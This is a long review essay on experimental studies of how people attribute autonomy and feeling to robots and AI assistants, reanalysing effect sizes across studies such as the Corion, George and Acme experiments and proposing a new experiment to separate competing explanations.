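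So it matters a good deal whether the hospital robot's maker mentions feelings. If the maker says only that the robot chooses its own routes and sets its priorities, some people may suspect that it also minds being hit by a trolley. If the maker adds that the robot feels nothing, most people will accept this, though they may still credit it with slightly more feeling than a robot that has to be pushed.

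A change in public attitudes may have contributed to the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release and the first two apparently before it. Each effect shrank by about three quarters, while the AIMS surveys found only modest changes in how much feeling Americans see in AI.

It is less clear that people believed what they read. The rating questions closely matched the statements, so a participant who had just read that Corion has no emotions could give a low rating by remembering the text. People also have no reason to dispute the description of an imaginary assistant like Corion. They might be more sceptical if a company said the same about a chatbot that had just told them it was lonely.

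The results show that people can rate a machine as highly autonomous and almost unfeeling when it is described that way. Judging by the first two experiments, the Corion that was autonomous but not sentient probably averaged roughly 70 for autonomy and 10 for sentience. That gap must have been far larger than for any real AI in the 26-entity study, since none of those AIs reached 40 for agency.

The article almost certainly contains a misprint in its fourth experiment. It reports 114 exclusions for failed attention checks in the "neither" group, compared with 9 to 22 in the other groups, but the reported total of 1,451 participants is only possible if the number was 14. The difference matters because excluding 114 people from one group might have made the groups no longer comparable.

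### Comparing the cross-effects

One team used a scale from 1 to 7 and the other a scale from 0 to 100, so we compare these results with those of Lee and colleagues using Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. Both teams reported F, whose square root is the difference divided by its standard error. With N people split into two equal halves, that standard error is 2/√N standard deviations, so d is 2√(F/N). The table uses the residual degrees of freedom (N minus 4, for the four groups) instead of N, which makes almost no difference with samples of this size.

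For example, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy in the third experiment had an F of 36.62 with 737 degrees of freedom, so d is 2√(36.62/737), or 0.45.

| Experiment | People | Effect of feeling on agency or autonomy ratings | Effect of reasoning or autonomy on feeling ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, games | 202 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Lee and colleagues, negotiation | 226 | 0.98 | 0.22 (not significant) |
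| Corion, third experiment | 741 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Corion, fourth experiment | 1,451 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

In all four experiments, feeling affected agency more than agency affected feeling. The effect was 1.6 to 1.8 times as large in three of them and more than four times as large in the negotiation. That famous result is the exception because feeling had an unusually large effect on agency, while the effect of agency on feeling (0.22) was close to those for Corion. Pauketat and colleagues could detect an effect of about this size because they had far more participants than Lee and colleagues, who could not.

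Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises perceived autonomy more than autonomy raises perceived sentience, but their formal comparison of autonomy and sentience pooled 42 effects on seven outcomes, including moral concern and fear of AI. The F values allow a more direct comparison of these two effects. The gap between them was 0.19 in the third experiment and 0.18 in the fourth. Combined, the experiments give a gap of about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.30. The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small by the usual rule of thumb.

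The Corion experiments are also a cleaner test because the two descriptions were about equally strong. In the third experiment, the autonomy description raised autonomy ratings by 3.32 standard deviations and the sentience description raised sentience ratings by 3.36. In the fourth, both figures were 2.55. In the negotiation, the figures were 0.80 for reasoning and 1.13 for feeling, which could have given feeling an advantage.

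Corion's cross-effects were also proportionally small. The sentience description affected autonomy ratings only about 15% as much as it affected sentience ratings. In Lee and colleagues' games study, the equivalent figure was about 75%, even though those participants also read about both capacities. The likely reason is that they had to guess much more than people who read about Corion. They answered questions about many things the descriptions had not covered, such as memory, morality and hunger, and a robot's feelings may have been one of their few clues.

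### Could the asymmetry come from the method?

As in the negotiation study, people who read that Corion cannot feel might rate its sentience near 0 whatever they read about its autonomy, but the fourth experiment shows little sign of this. The problem would affect only the two unfeeling versions of Corion, because the sentient versions scored well away from either end of the scale. Autonomy would therefore have a smaller effect on ratings of the unfeeling versions than on ratings of the sentient ones, which is an interaction. If autonomy had made no difference to ratings of the unfeeling versions, the interaction would have been as strong as the main effect, with an F of around 22, but its F was 0.57.

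Another problem is that a sentient machine without autonomy is hard to imagine, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge, and their story about the breeze makes it harder. If they combined the two versions in the obvious way, the sentient Corion without autonomy was switched off when the breeze arrived and yet felt intense pleasure. Readers might reasonably have concluded that it was not completely off, and so rated it higher for autonomy. But this would also produce an interaction between sentience and autonomy, because the autonomous versions have no such contradiction. Neither experiment found a significant interaction, so confusion about this version cannot be the main reason for the asymmetry, though it could explain a small part of it.

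The questions overlap with the descriptions too, as they did in Lee and colleagues' studies, but here the most obvious overlap should have made the asymmetry look smaller. An assistant that turns itself on when the room cools must have sensed the change, and one of the sentience questions was about perceiving with the senses. This should have inflated the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience, yet that effect was still the smaller of the two.

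### How autonomy differs from agency

Autonomy and agency overlap, but a machine can have much more of one than the other. A calculator, for example, is good at arithmetic but has no goals. Every version of Corion could calculate, solve problems and summarise information, so the experiments varied only whether it controlled itself and chose its own aims. People are less willing to see these parts of agency in real machines than any others.

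The Corion experiments therefore show that feeling makes a machine seem more like something with a will of its own, but not that it makes the machine seem better at reasoning or remembering. Lee and colleagues' agency score included questions about emotions, so neither set of experiments isolates the effect of feeling on perceived intelligence. The same cross-effect was larger in both sets.

Pauketat and colleagues also used a six-question scale of "mind perception", which covered both thinking analytically and having feelings. Sentience raised this score much more than autonomy did, by about 2.5 standard deviations compared with 0.8 in the third experiment. Because the scale included feelings, the sentience description would have raised the score even if nobody changed their mind about Corion's thinking, so the result doesn't show that sentience made Corion seem cleverer. The data are public,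 so researchers could analyse the thinking questions separately.

Other work suggests that autonomy may not always make a machine seem more able to feel. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seeing an AI as autonomous was associated with seeing it as more competent, but less warm and less capable of feeling pain and pleasure. A machine that works alone can seem cold, whereas Corion's curiosity about the wind may have made its independence appealing. The size and even the direction of the effect could therefore depend on what the machine does autonomously.

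### An experiment that found neither cross-effect

The effects also did not appear in an older bargaining experiment. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2014), 186 business school students divided lottery tickets with a computer agent over six rounds of the ultimatum game. Half read that the agent decided on their offers as it intended, and half read that it threw a die to decide. The agent's human face either stayed neutral or showed joy at fair offers and sadness or anger at unfair ones.

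The students then rated the agent on 24 qualities, which de Melo and colleagues reduced to two scores. Acting on intentions raised the agency score (d of about 0.60) and showing emotion raised the patiency score (about 0.78). Neither had a statistically significant effect on the other score. The article doesn't give the sizes of these cross-effects, but with this many students any effect larger than about 0.29 would have been significant, so both observed effects were smaller. Allowing for sampling error, the true effects could still have been as large as Corion's, but they are very unlikely to have been as large as the 0.98 in the negotiation.

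Showing emotion likely had so little effect on agency because of what the agency score measured, which was mostly planning, thought, thoroughness, organisation and acting on goals. If emotional machines mainly seem more socially aware, and not more intelligent, a score like this would hardly change.

The other reason is that de Melo and colleagues used varimax rotation, as the 2007 survey did. This method produces two scores with no overall correlation. If an emotional face gave students the impression that the agent had more of a mind in general, the method would tend to remove some of what the two ratings had in common. That makes cross-effects harder to find, though it does not force them to be zero. Averaging the thinking questions and the feeling questions separately would have been a fairer test.

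A robot experiment in *EmoACT* (2025), a paper on a system for giving artificial agents emotions, supports the first explanation. People rated a robot that often displayed emotion higher than a basic one on feeling pain, pleasure and joy, and on recognising emotions. No other differences were statistically significant. Recognising emotions counts as agency in the 2007 scheme, so an average agency score could have risen even if nobody thought the robot was better at planning. The experiment did not vary agency separately, so it could not test the reverse effect.

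Appearance can also push the two ratings in opposite directions. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) showed 730 people six robot faces ranging from very mechanical to very human. People generally saw more agency and more patiency in the more human faces. But they rated one eerie, nearly human face noticeably higher on patiency than the face before it in the series, and slightly lower on agency. If seeing more feeling always led people to see more agency, both ratings should have risen. However, faces differ in many ways, and the eeriness itself may have lowered the agency rating.

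### Indirect tests

Some experiments varied both capacities but reported how people treated or judged the machine instead of how much mind they saw in it. These results can still show roughly whether describing one capacity changes how people see the other. If telling people that a robot can feel makes it seem much more capable, that description should change their behaviour in some of the same ways as telling them that it can plan.

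In another of their studies, Oudah and colleagues gave 150 people one-line descriptions of a robot as able or unable to feel pain, and as able or unable to plan and exercise self-control. Each person decided how much money to give the robot in a dictator game, and how much to entrust to it in a game where it received triple the amount and could return some. People gave more to robots described as able to feel and entrusted more to robots described as able to plan, and each effect held regardless of the robot's other described ability.

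This suggests that people treated the two statements separately, as they mostly did with Corion. But it does not rule out small cross-effects, because each group had fewer than 40 people, and a slight increase in how capable a robot seems would have an even smaller effect on how much money people trust it with.

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) took a similar approach with moral judgements. They gave 625 British participants one of five descriptions of "Alice", who was either a human or a machine with high or low agency and high or low patiency. Participants rated Alice on three agency questions (self-restraint, telling right from wrong and memory) and three patiency questions (fear, awareness and personality). These ratings could have been used to test both cross-effects again, but the article only shows them in a graph and reports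 no test of either effect.

Participants then judged Alice's actions in nine stories, including one in which Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues estimated how the perceived wrongness of an action depended on how harmful and how intentional it seemed, each scored from 0 to 1. For a completely unintended action that did the greatest possible harm, their equations give a wrongness of about 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency and 0.37 for a human. More agency thus made people judge the machine more like a person, whose actions they consider less wrong when the harm is unintended. Patiency had no consistent effect.

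If describing Alice as able to feel had greatly increased its perceived agency, the description should have shifted these judgements in the same direction. This is weak evidence against a large cross-effect, because the equations may use the ratings people gave rather than the descriptions they read. In that case, the equations have already separated perceived patiency from perceived agency, and a cross-effect between the two would not show up.

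### Attempts that failed to change perceived agency

To measure how agency affects perceived feeling, researchers must first change how much agency people see. This is harder with a real robot than with an imaginary assistant. In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) had 49 students make choices with advice from Cozmo, a small toy robot programmed to show high or low agency and high or low patiency. Agency ratings did not differ significantly between the high-agency and low-agency versions.

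During the study, Lefkeli and colleagues noticed students making eye contact with Cozmo and talking to it as soon as they met it, so the team asked the remaining 34 students what they expected of a robot. On a 10-point scale, their expectations averaged 6.7 for the capacity to plan and act and 3.3 for the capacity to sense and feel. The team concluded that people already believed robots have agency, and did not attribute less of it to Cozmo when it behaved as if it had little. But with only about 12 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

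A more recent attempt with a chatbot companion was also inconclusive. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* describes an experiment in which some people were encouraged to think of the AI as having a mind and others to think of it as mindless. Agency ratings rose by 0.52 points in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Patiency ratings rose by 0.11 in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second. The analysis included only about 36 people, and neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Because the experiment varied "mind" as a whole, even a clear result could not have shown whether judgements of agency affected judgements of patiency, or the reverse.

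## Why might feeling imply agency more than the reverse?

If the asymmetry between the two cross-effects is not just a product of the questionnaires, it may reflect how people think minds work. Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

### Wants, news and the mark of a mind

Feelings give a being reasons to act. If the hospital robot is frightened of the lift, it presumably wants to avoid it, and people may assume that it will try. The ability to calculate doesn't imply any such wants, since a pocket calculator can multiply without caring about the answer. If this is why people infer agency from feeling, a description of fear should raise ratings for having goals and making choices but barely change ratings for memory. Fear and hunger should also raise the ratings for goals and choices more than a sensation that the robot neither likes nor dislikes. The pattern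 should hold for animals and people too, because the argument isn't specific to machines.

But a being can want something without being able to act on it. In the 2007 survey, people thought an infant could feel a great deal but gave it little agency, although a baby clearly wants its milk. The survey's scheme counts desire as patiency, so an agency score should rise only if people also think the being can act on what it wants.

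Another possibility is that people already expect machines to compute. Hearing that a robot can reason then doesn't surprise them much, whereas hearing that it can feel does, and may change their whole view of the machine. If so, more surprising descriptions should have larger effects, and the asymmetry should shrink or even reverse for an animal, which people expect to feel but not to calculate. The Corion experiments count somewhat against this idea, because an assistant that picks its own goals is also surprising, yet the asymmetry remained.

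Or people may treat feeling as the main sign that something has a mind. Once they decide that a robot has a mind, they may credit it with whatever else they think minds can do. If so, feeling should raise ratings for every mental capacity, including memory, but mainly among people who conclude that the robot has a mind.

In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2024) reanalysed six studies, with 967 people in all, to look for a link between feeling and having a mind. Everyone had met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. They rated Ray from 1 to 7 on Malle's three groups of capacities and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. About half said yes.

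Each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, with the other two ratings held constant. For someone with a 50% probability of saying yes, one more point for feeling would raise it to 64%. An extra point for perceiving, knowing and remembering would raise it to 58%, and one for moral and social reasoning would raise it only to 52%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

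These results fit the idea that feeling is the mark of a mind, but they don't establish it. Koban and Banks point out that people may have first decided that Ray had a mind, then rated it higher for feeling to match. They also suggest that feeling may have counted for more because people don't expect it of a robot, which is the news explanation.

The idea also assumes that deciding Ray has a mind leads people to see more agency in it. If so, people who said Ray had a mind should have rated its moral and social reasoning higher than people who saw just as much feeling in it but said it had no mind. There was little sign of this. Those who said Ray had a mind did rate its memory and perception higher, so any effect on agency might be limited to those capacities.

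### The case for the opposite direction

*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols, 2011) argues for an "agency model", in which simple features such as eyes, distinctive movement and interactive behaviour lead people to classify something as an agent, and this automatically inclines them to attribute feelings to it. Being an agent in this sense takes much less than planning or self-control, so a frog easily qualifies, although it was rated low on agency in the 2007 survey.

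To test the model, Arico and Nichols gave people two seconds to accept or reject each of a series of pairings, such as an insect with "feels pain". People attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects 70% of the time, compared with 10% for plants and 6% for vehicles. If eyes and movement incline people to say yes, and their considered beliefs then overrule that inclination, the conflict should slow their answer. People were slower to deny feelings to insects than to vehicles, as this predicts.

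Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, observe that people who are slow to deny that something has feelings still deny it. They also report that people were slow to deny feelings to plants, which have no eyes and rarely seem to interact with anyone. Perhaps people hesitate over living things in general, or find it hard to say whether an insect feels pain. Neither explanation would require an automatic step from agency to feeling.

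Other evidence for such a step comes from how people describe moving things. Theriault and Young describe a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a large triangle chases two smaller shapes around a box. Viewers described a bully, a brave little triangle and a fit of fury, so they gave the shapes emotions as well as aims, though they may have been speaking loosely. In a later study by Waytz and colleagues, people watched videos of robots, and some were paid for correctly predicting what the robot would do next. Those people rated the robots as more humanlike on a set of qualities that included intentions, desires and emotions. Because the set mixes agency with patiency, the result can't show that one led to the other.

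Björnsson and Shepherd ran a more direct test. They described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person, and varied what produces its behaviour. In one pair of descriptions, the machine either always does the same thing given the same inputs (deterministic) or may do different things (indeterministic). In another pair, scientists either can or cannot predict and control what it does. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the machine has free will and a conscious mental life, in the third and largest of their experiments, with 300 people.

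| Description of the machine | Free will | Conscious mental life |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1.96 | 3.08 |
| Indeterministic | 3.38 | 3.71 |
| Controllable | 2.91 | 3.56 |
| Uncontrollable | 3.90 | 3.38 |

Indeterminism raised both free will and consciousness ratings, and its effect on consciousness was more than twice as large in the two earlier experiments. So changing one aspect of agency can change how much feeling people see. But more agency does not always bring more feeling, since making the machine uncontrollable raised its free will rating by about a point and did not change its consciousness rating. A machine that repeats itself exactly may also have struck people as crude, which would lower both ratings without either affecting the other.

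Björnsson and Shepherd also asked participants whether the machine's behaviour could be explained by what it wants and believes. They compared many statistical models of which ratings influenced which. Models in which perceived consciousness influenced perceived wants and beliefs did better than models with the reverse influence, as one would expect if feelings imply wants. This support is modest because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and the comparison assumes that the models leave out no important influence.

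The agency model can also explain the asymmetry. Sytsma writes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that Fiala, Arico and Nichols call it a platitude of our culture that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. People might be just as inclined to infer feeling from agency as agency from feeling, but hold back from attributing feeling to a robot because of this platitude. They would have no similar reason to deny that a feeling robot can act. If so, the asymmetry should disappear when people answer too quickly to reflect, or when they judge something the platitude does not cover.

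However, the platitude cannot be much of a barrier, because people who read only about Corion's autonomy readily inferred some feeling, even without time pressure.

### Companies that think but don't feel

All these explanations assume that people can imagine thinking without feeling. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) tested this by asking people how natural sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). According to Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, sentences about what Acme believes, intends, wants, knows or has decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about joy, depression, pain, a sudden urge or a vivid mental image averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

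Knobe and Prinz then tried the same emotions with and without the word "feeling". Saying that Acme "regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but saying that it "is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Being upset scored 5.3, and feeling upset scored 1.9. They concluded that people think a company can be in such a state but cannot feel it. It also sounded natural to say that Acme wants to change its image, so people can speak of wants without feelings. This is compatible with the idea that feelings imply wants, because that idea doesn't require wants to imply feelings.

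Sytsma and Machery repeated the first part with 51 students and got a similar split, but they doubt that the split has much to do with feeling. "Great joy" may sound odd because a company cannot smile, laugh or cry as a joyful being can. To illustrate, they asked other students about plain behaviour. Acme building a factory scored 6.7, and Acme eating a burrito scored 1.2.

The wording is also a problem, because the sentence without "feeling" said that Acme was upset about a court ruling, while the one with "feeling" gave no reason. Huebner notes that Arico found that context significantly affected such judgements. Huebner and colleagues replicated the original result but also found differences between East Asian and Western settings.

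People may not take these sentences to be about the company itself. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally hear them as statements about its members, much as "the team is tired" means that the players are. But Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, present evidence that people do attribute agency and responsibility to groups. The company studies therefore show that people readily talk about companies as thinking without feeling, but they are weaker evidence that people believe companies do so.

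Knobe and Prinz also asked about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. It could think, plan, make requests and complain when people got them wrong. When asked whether it could feel happy or sad, people gave it an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. They weren't told that the chair had feelings, though its complaints were a strong hint. There is no platitude that enchanted chairs are unfeeling, so we would expect this result if people infer feeling from agency unless something stops them.

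### Robots that think and see but don't feel

Robots make a better test than companies because they are individuals and can behave as people do. In *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, published in Scientific American, Knobe describes a study by Huebner of a robot that acted exactly like a human. People would say that it "believes that triangles have three sides", but not that it "feels happy when it gets what it wants". Since the robot could do everything a happy person does, a lack of human behaviour cannot explain the difference. Of these results, this one most clearly shows people attributing thought without feeling.

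The best-known robot in this literature, Jimmy from Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), is simpler. It has a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and moves a box of the right colour when told to. According to Sytsma, people tended to accept that Jimmy saw red but deny that it felt pain or anger.

This result is only about seeing without feeling pain, and it agrees with Weisman and colleagues' finding that people group seeing with remembering. Sytsma and Machery suggested that people deny a robot valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. That fits the idea that feelings imply wants, because pain matters to whoever has it, while seeing red may not. Sytsma later preferred a different account, in which people think Jimmy can see red because the red is on the box itself, but can't feel pain because there is no pain there to feel.

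Some people may deny pain to Jimmy because it has no flesh, whatever they think about its mind. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that about 70% of people thought a wounded soldier who feels nothing during a battle still has pain. Reuter and Sytsma take such answers to mean that most people think of pain as located in the body. The lack of flesh would not explain why people also denied anger to Jimmy.

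Fiala, Arico and Nichols objected to the other half of the result. They suspected that people said Jimmy "saw" red only because they had no other way to say that it had registered the colour. When people could tick any of several statements, including that Jimmy had "detected", "located" or "identified" its target, only 28% ticked "saw". But only 57% ticked "saw" for a human student doing the same task, and half ticked "detected", so something about the list must have put people off ticking them. Sytsma improved the wording and order of the statements over four follow-up studies, and the share who said that Jimmy saw the box rose from 42% to a clear majority.

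Sytsma also mentions a version of Jimmy with a changing face on a screen. According to the agency model, a face is one of the signs that should incline people to attribute feelings, yet people still accepted that Jimmy could see and denied that it felt pain. The model's supporters can reply that people had time to overrule this inclination before answering.

### The computer that could feel fear

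If people don't expect machines to feel, a feeling machine should surprise them more than a planning machine does. *Feeling robots and human zombies* comes close to testing this, but it measured unease rather than surprise. In its second experiment, 45 people from subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, read about an invented supercomputer. One group read that it was like a normal computer but more powerful, a second that it could plan ahead and control itself, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

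| Supercomputer | Unease | Perceived agency | Perceived patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but powerful | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.03 |
| Plans and controls itself | 1.36 | 3.97 | 1.03 |
| Feels hunger and fear | 3.27 | 1.83 | 4.53 |

People found the computer that could feel far more unsettling than the one that could plan. Gray and Wegner attributed this partly to familiarity, since some machines already have significant agency. But the agency ratings do not support the rest of the news explanation. If hearing about feelings made people rethink the whole machine, they should have rated the feeling computer higher for agency than the ordinary one, but the two averages were identical. The agency questions covered only planning and self-control, so overlap with emotion could not have inflated the ratings. With 15 people in each group, though, the data are compatible with a true difference of about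 0.6 points in either direction, so an effect as large as Corion's is still possible.

People also did not already assume that computers plan. The ordinary supercomputer scored only 1.83 for agency. In a separate check, 28 people rated how well words for agency and feeling characterise typical computers, giving an average of 1.26 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.20 for humans. People do expect computers to calculate and remember, so the news explanation might work for those capacities, but it works less well for planning and self-control.

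A third experiment replaced the computer with a man. People felt more uneasy about a man who could not feel (2.88) than about one who could not plan (1.98) or a normal man (1.88). Both disabilities are unexpected in a man, so surprise alone can't explain why only one was unsettling. Feeling seems to matter more to people's idea of a human mind than planning does, which favours the explanation that people treat feeling as the mark of a mind.

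The asymmetry may also extend beyond machines, judging by the ratings of the man's mind. The man without feeling scored lower for agency than the normal man (3.50 versus 4.14), but the man without agency scored slightly higher for feeling (4.10 versus 3.68). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the experiment had only 44 participants.

Later studies found the same kind of unease. Grundke, Stein and Appel, in *Mind-Reading Machines*, cite a 2020 study by Appel and colleagues in which a robot that could feel seemed eeriest, followed by one with agency and then one that was only a tool. Taylor and colleagues reported a similar result for smart speakers that year.

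Grundke and colleagues then found the reverse for robots that read human minds. In two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, a robot that could detect thoughts seemed eerier than one that could detect emotions. They had predicted this because people are used to others noticing their emotions but not their thoughts. So emotions are not always more unsettling than thoughts, and unfamiliarity probably matters. Loss of privacy may matter too, since most people would rather keep their thoughts to themselves.

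### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could test all these explanations if it varied both the kind of being and its description. Half the participants would read about a computer and half about a newly discovered sea creature, which they would expect to feel more and calculate less. Within each half, one group would read nothing more. Each of the other groups would read one further description: that the being feels fear and pain, that it senses a faint hum it neither likes nor dislikes, that it remembers and calculates, that it sets its own goals, or only that it has a mind.

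Everyone would then rate the being's memory, choice of goals and fear separately, and say how surprising the description was and whether the being has a mind. No agency question would mention emotions. Half of each group would have two seconds to answer each question, and the other half could take as long as they liked.

| Explanation | What should happen with the computer | What should happen with the sea creature |
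|---|---|---|
| Feelings imply wants | Fear raises ratings for choosing goals but hardly for memory, and the hum does little | The same |
| Feeling is news | The most surprising descriptions have the largest cross-effects | The asymmetry shrinks or reverses |
| Feeling is the mark of a mind | Fear and the hum both raise ratings for memory and goals, as does simply saying that it has a mind | The same |
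| People hold back from inferring feeling | The asymmetry disappears when people have to hurry | There is little asymmetry at any speed |

More than one explanation could be right, in which case the results would be a mixture of what each predicts. The experiment would also need nearly 1,000 people per group to reliably detect an asymmetry the size of the one in the Corion experiments, which was about 0.18 standard deviations. Researchers could start with the groups that read about fear, about goals or nothing further, since these are enough to show whether the asymmetry also appears with an animal instead of a computer.

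## Does doing or suffering harm change how a machine's mind is seen?

In most of the experiments so far, people learned what a machine can do or feel from a description or from its behaviour. Other researchers tell people a story in which a machine hurts someone, or in which someone hurts or helps it. If people then rate the machine's mind differently, the event has changed how they see it, even though they were told nothing new about its abilities. Much of this work starts from moral typecasting theory, which predicts that agency and patiency move in opposite directions.

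### Doers and sufferers

Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, argue that people understand a good or bad act as having a doer and someone who benefits or suffers, as a theft has a thief and a victim. Once people see someone in one role, they should find it harder to see that person in the other, so heroes and villains should seem less sensitive to pain, and victims less blameworthy. People should also fill in a missing role, which psychologists call dyadic completion. If a porter deliberately rams the hospital robot with a trolley, onlookers should therefore start to see the robot as a victim, and think it more able to feel and less responsible for what it does.

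In the simplest of the seven studies, 69 people read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Sam and Roger were each described as either 5 or 25 years old. People held Sam less responsible when he was 5 than when he was 25, and thought Roger felt more pain at the younger age. This fits the theory, but people may just believe that children are both more delicate and less responsible, without either belief affecting the other. In other studies, Gray and Wegner therefore increased one quality in steps and measured the other. They report that as one rose, the other fell, across a range of people and situations.

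### Why the description experiments found the opposite

Descriptions of feeling made Lee and colleagues' robots and the imaginary assistant Corion seem more able to act. This is compatible with typecasting, which concerns a role in one episode, such as being stabbed, rather than a general capacity, such as being able to feel pain. In the Corion story, the boss blamed and overworked every version of the assistant, so all the groups saw it in the same role and typecasting had little chance to create differences between them.

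Gray and Wegner also measured something closer to moral agency, because they asked mostly about responsibility and intention rather than memory or planning. People might blame a robot less once they see it as a victim, but still think it can navigate just as well.

To reconcile typecasting with the 2007 survey, Gray and Wegner suggest that it concerns only whether a character leans towards agency or patiency, which is the smaller of the survey's two unrotated components, and not how much mind the character has overall. Suppose a story makes a robot seem to have more of a mind, which adds 1 point to both ratings, and also makes it look like a victim, which adds half a point to patiency and subtracts half a point from agency. Patiency then rises by 1.5 points and agency by 0.5, so both ratings rise even though typecasting pushes them in opposite directions.

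This makes the theory compatible with the description experiments, but also harder to test. If the two influences can be of any size, perceived agency could rise, fall or stay the same when a robot becomes a victim. The best test uses an event that reveals as little as possible about what the robot can do.

### A robot stabbed with a scalpel

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, reported four experiments in which intentional harm made people see more mind in an unconscious victim. In one, a nurse either did her job properly or deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). Other victims were a corpse and a robot called George. In a fifth experiment, the victims were conscious, and harm made people see less mind in them.

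People read one of two versions of a story about George, a complex social robot that could detect and show emotions. In one version, his caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly re-oiled his circuits. In the other, Dr Richardson envied George's creator and regularly stabbed a scalpel into George's sensors. People who read about the stabbing thought George more capable of feeling pain than those who read about the re-oiling, and this was associated with higher ratings of both his agency and his patiency.

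The higher agency ratings fit poorly with typecasting, which predicts that victims will seem less like agents. They fit dyadic completion only if people who need a victim attribute a whole mind to it, not just the ability to suffer. However, as Küster and Swiderska (2020) point out in *Seeing the mind of robots*, the overall measure of mind combined agency with feeling. A rise in that measure could come mostly from feeling.

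In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Marieke Wieringa and three colleagues repeated the George experiment in two studies with far more people (429 and 677). The first study used the original wording. In the second, Richardson had created the robot, was bored with maintaining it and knew that the stabbing harmed it. Both studies also added a version of George with no emotional abilities. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

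| Study and version of George | Pain, stabbed | Pain, re-oiled | Agency, stabbed | Agency, re-oiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, shows emotion | 2.95 | 2.61 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| First, no emotion | 2.09 | 1.84 | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| Second, shows emotion | 2.73 | 2.14 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Second, no emotion | 1.57 | 1.34 | 3.69 | 3.53 |

The stabbing raised pain ratings in all four comparisons, and its overall effect was statistically significant in both studies. The average rise across the two studies was small, at about 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.5), and even the stabbed robots scored below the midpoint of 4. Describing George as able to detect and show emotions raised pain ratings more, by 0.8 points in one study and 1.0 in the other.

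Ratings of George's agency barely changed, falling by an average of about 0.05 points across the two studies, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.1. Any fall of the kind typecasting predicts, or rise of the kind Ward and colleagues found, was therefore probably small. A floor on the scale can't explain the result, because the ratings were near the middle and could have moved either way. People also noticed that Richardson was behaving badly, since they rated the stabbing far more wrong than the oiling.

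More surprisingly, ratings of the other feelings did not rise either. In the first study, George's average patiency rating, excluding pain, was almost the same whether Richardson stabbed him or oiled him. Harm made people a little less sure that the robot feels no pain, but no less sure that it feels no joy, hunger or pride.

The word "dehumanized" in the paper's title comes from a further analysis. Among people who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing rated the rest of his mind about 0.2 points lower. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may excuse the harm by denying that a robot has a mind, or may first react to the cruelty and then remind themselves that George is a machine.

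But the same result would appear if the stabbing changed only the answer about pain. A sceptic who would normally rate George 1 for everything might give a 2 for pain after the stabbing. The analysis compares this sceptic with people in the oiling group who gave a 2 for pain without a stabbing to prompt it, and who probably saw more mind in George to begin with. The sceptic's other ratings look low by comparison, although the stabbing did not lower them. The figures fit this simpler account, because the supposed humanising and dehumanising effects almost exactly cancel out, leaving overall changes of −0.05 and −0.01 points.

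### A burned face, a taser and a flower

Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of 253 people saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic. A hand pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower, and the face was either unmarked or had a burn on one side. This design separates harm from intention, since someone can offer a flower to a wounded robot or threaten an unhurt one.

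The burn raised ratings of both pain and patiency. The taser and the flower led to similar ratings, so there was no clear sign that cruelty or kindness made a face seem more able to feel. Küster and Swiderska did not ask about agency because they regarded it as a trait of those who act, so the study can't show whether the burn also raised perceived agency.

The effect on the robot was also smaller than the overall result suggests. Averaged over the taser and the flower, the burn raised the robotic face's patiency from about 2.1 to 2.4, and the human face's from about 4.1 to 4.9. With only about 32 people per picture, the robot's rise could easily be due to chance. Its pain ratings rose more, by about 0.6 points, but that rise would not be clearly significant on its own. The difference in the burn's effect on the two faces could also be due to chance.

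The human face is also a problem for the idea that harm makes people see a mind only where they had seen none. People should have seen less mind in a conscious victim, as they did in Ward and colleagues' fifth experiment, but they saw more in the burned human face. A burn also gives people new information, because only something like skin can burn. They may have thought that a robot with skin was more likely to feel pain, regardless of who had hurt it or why.

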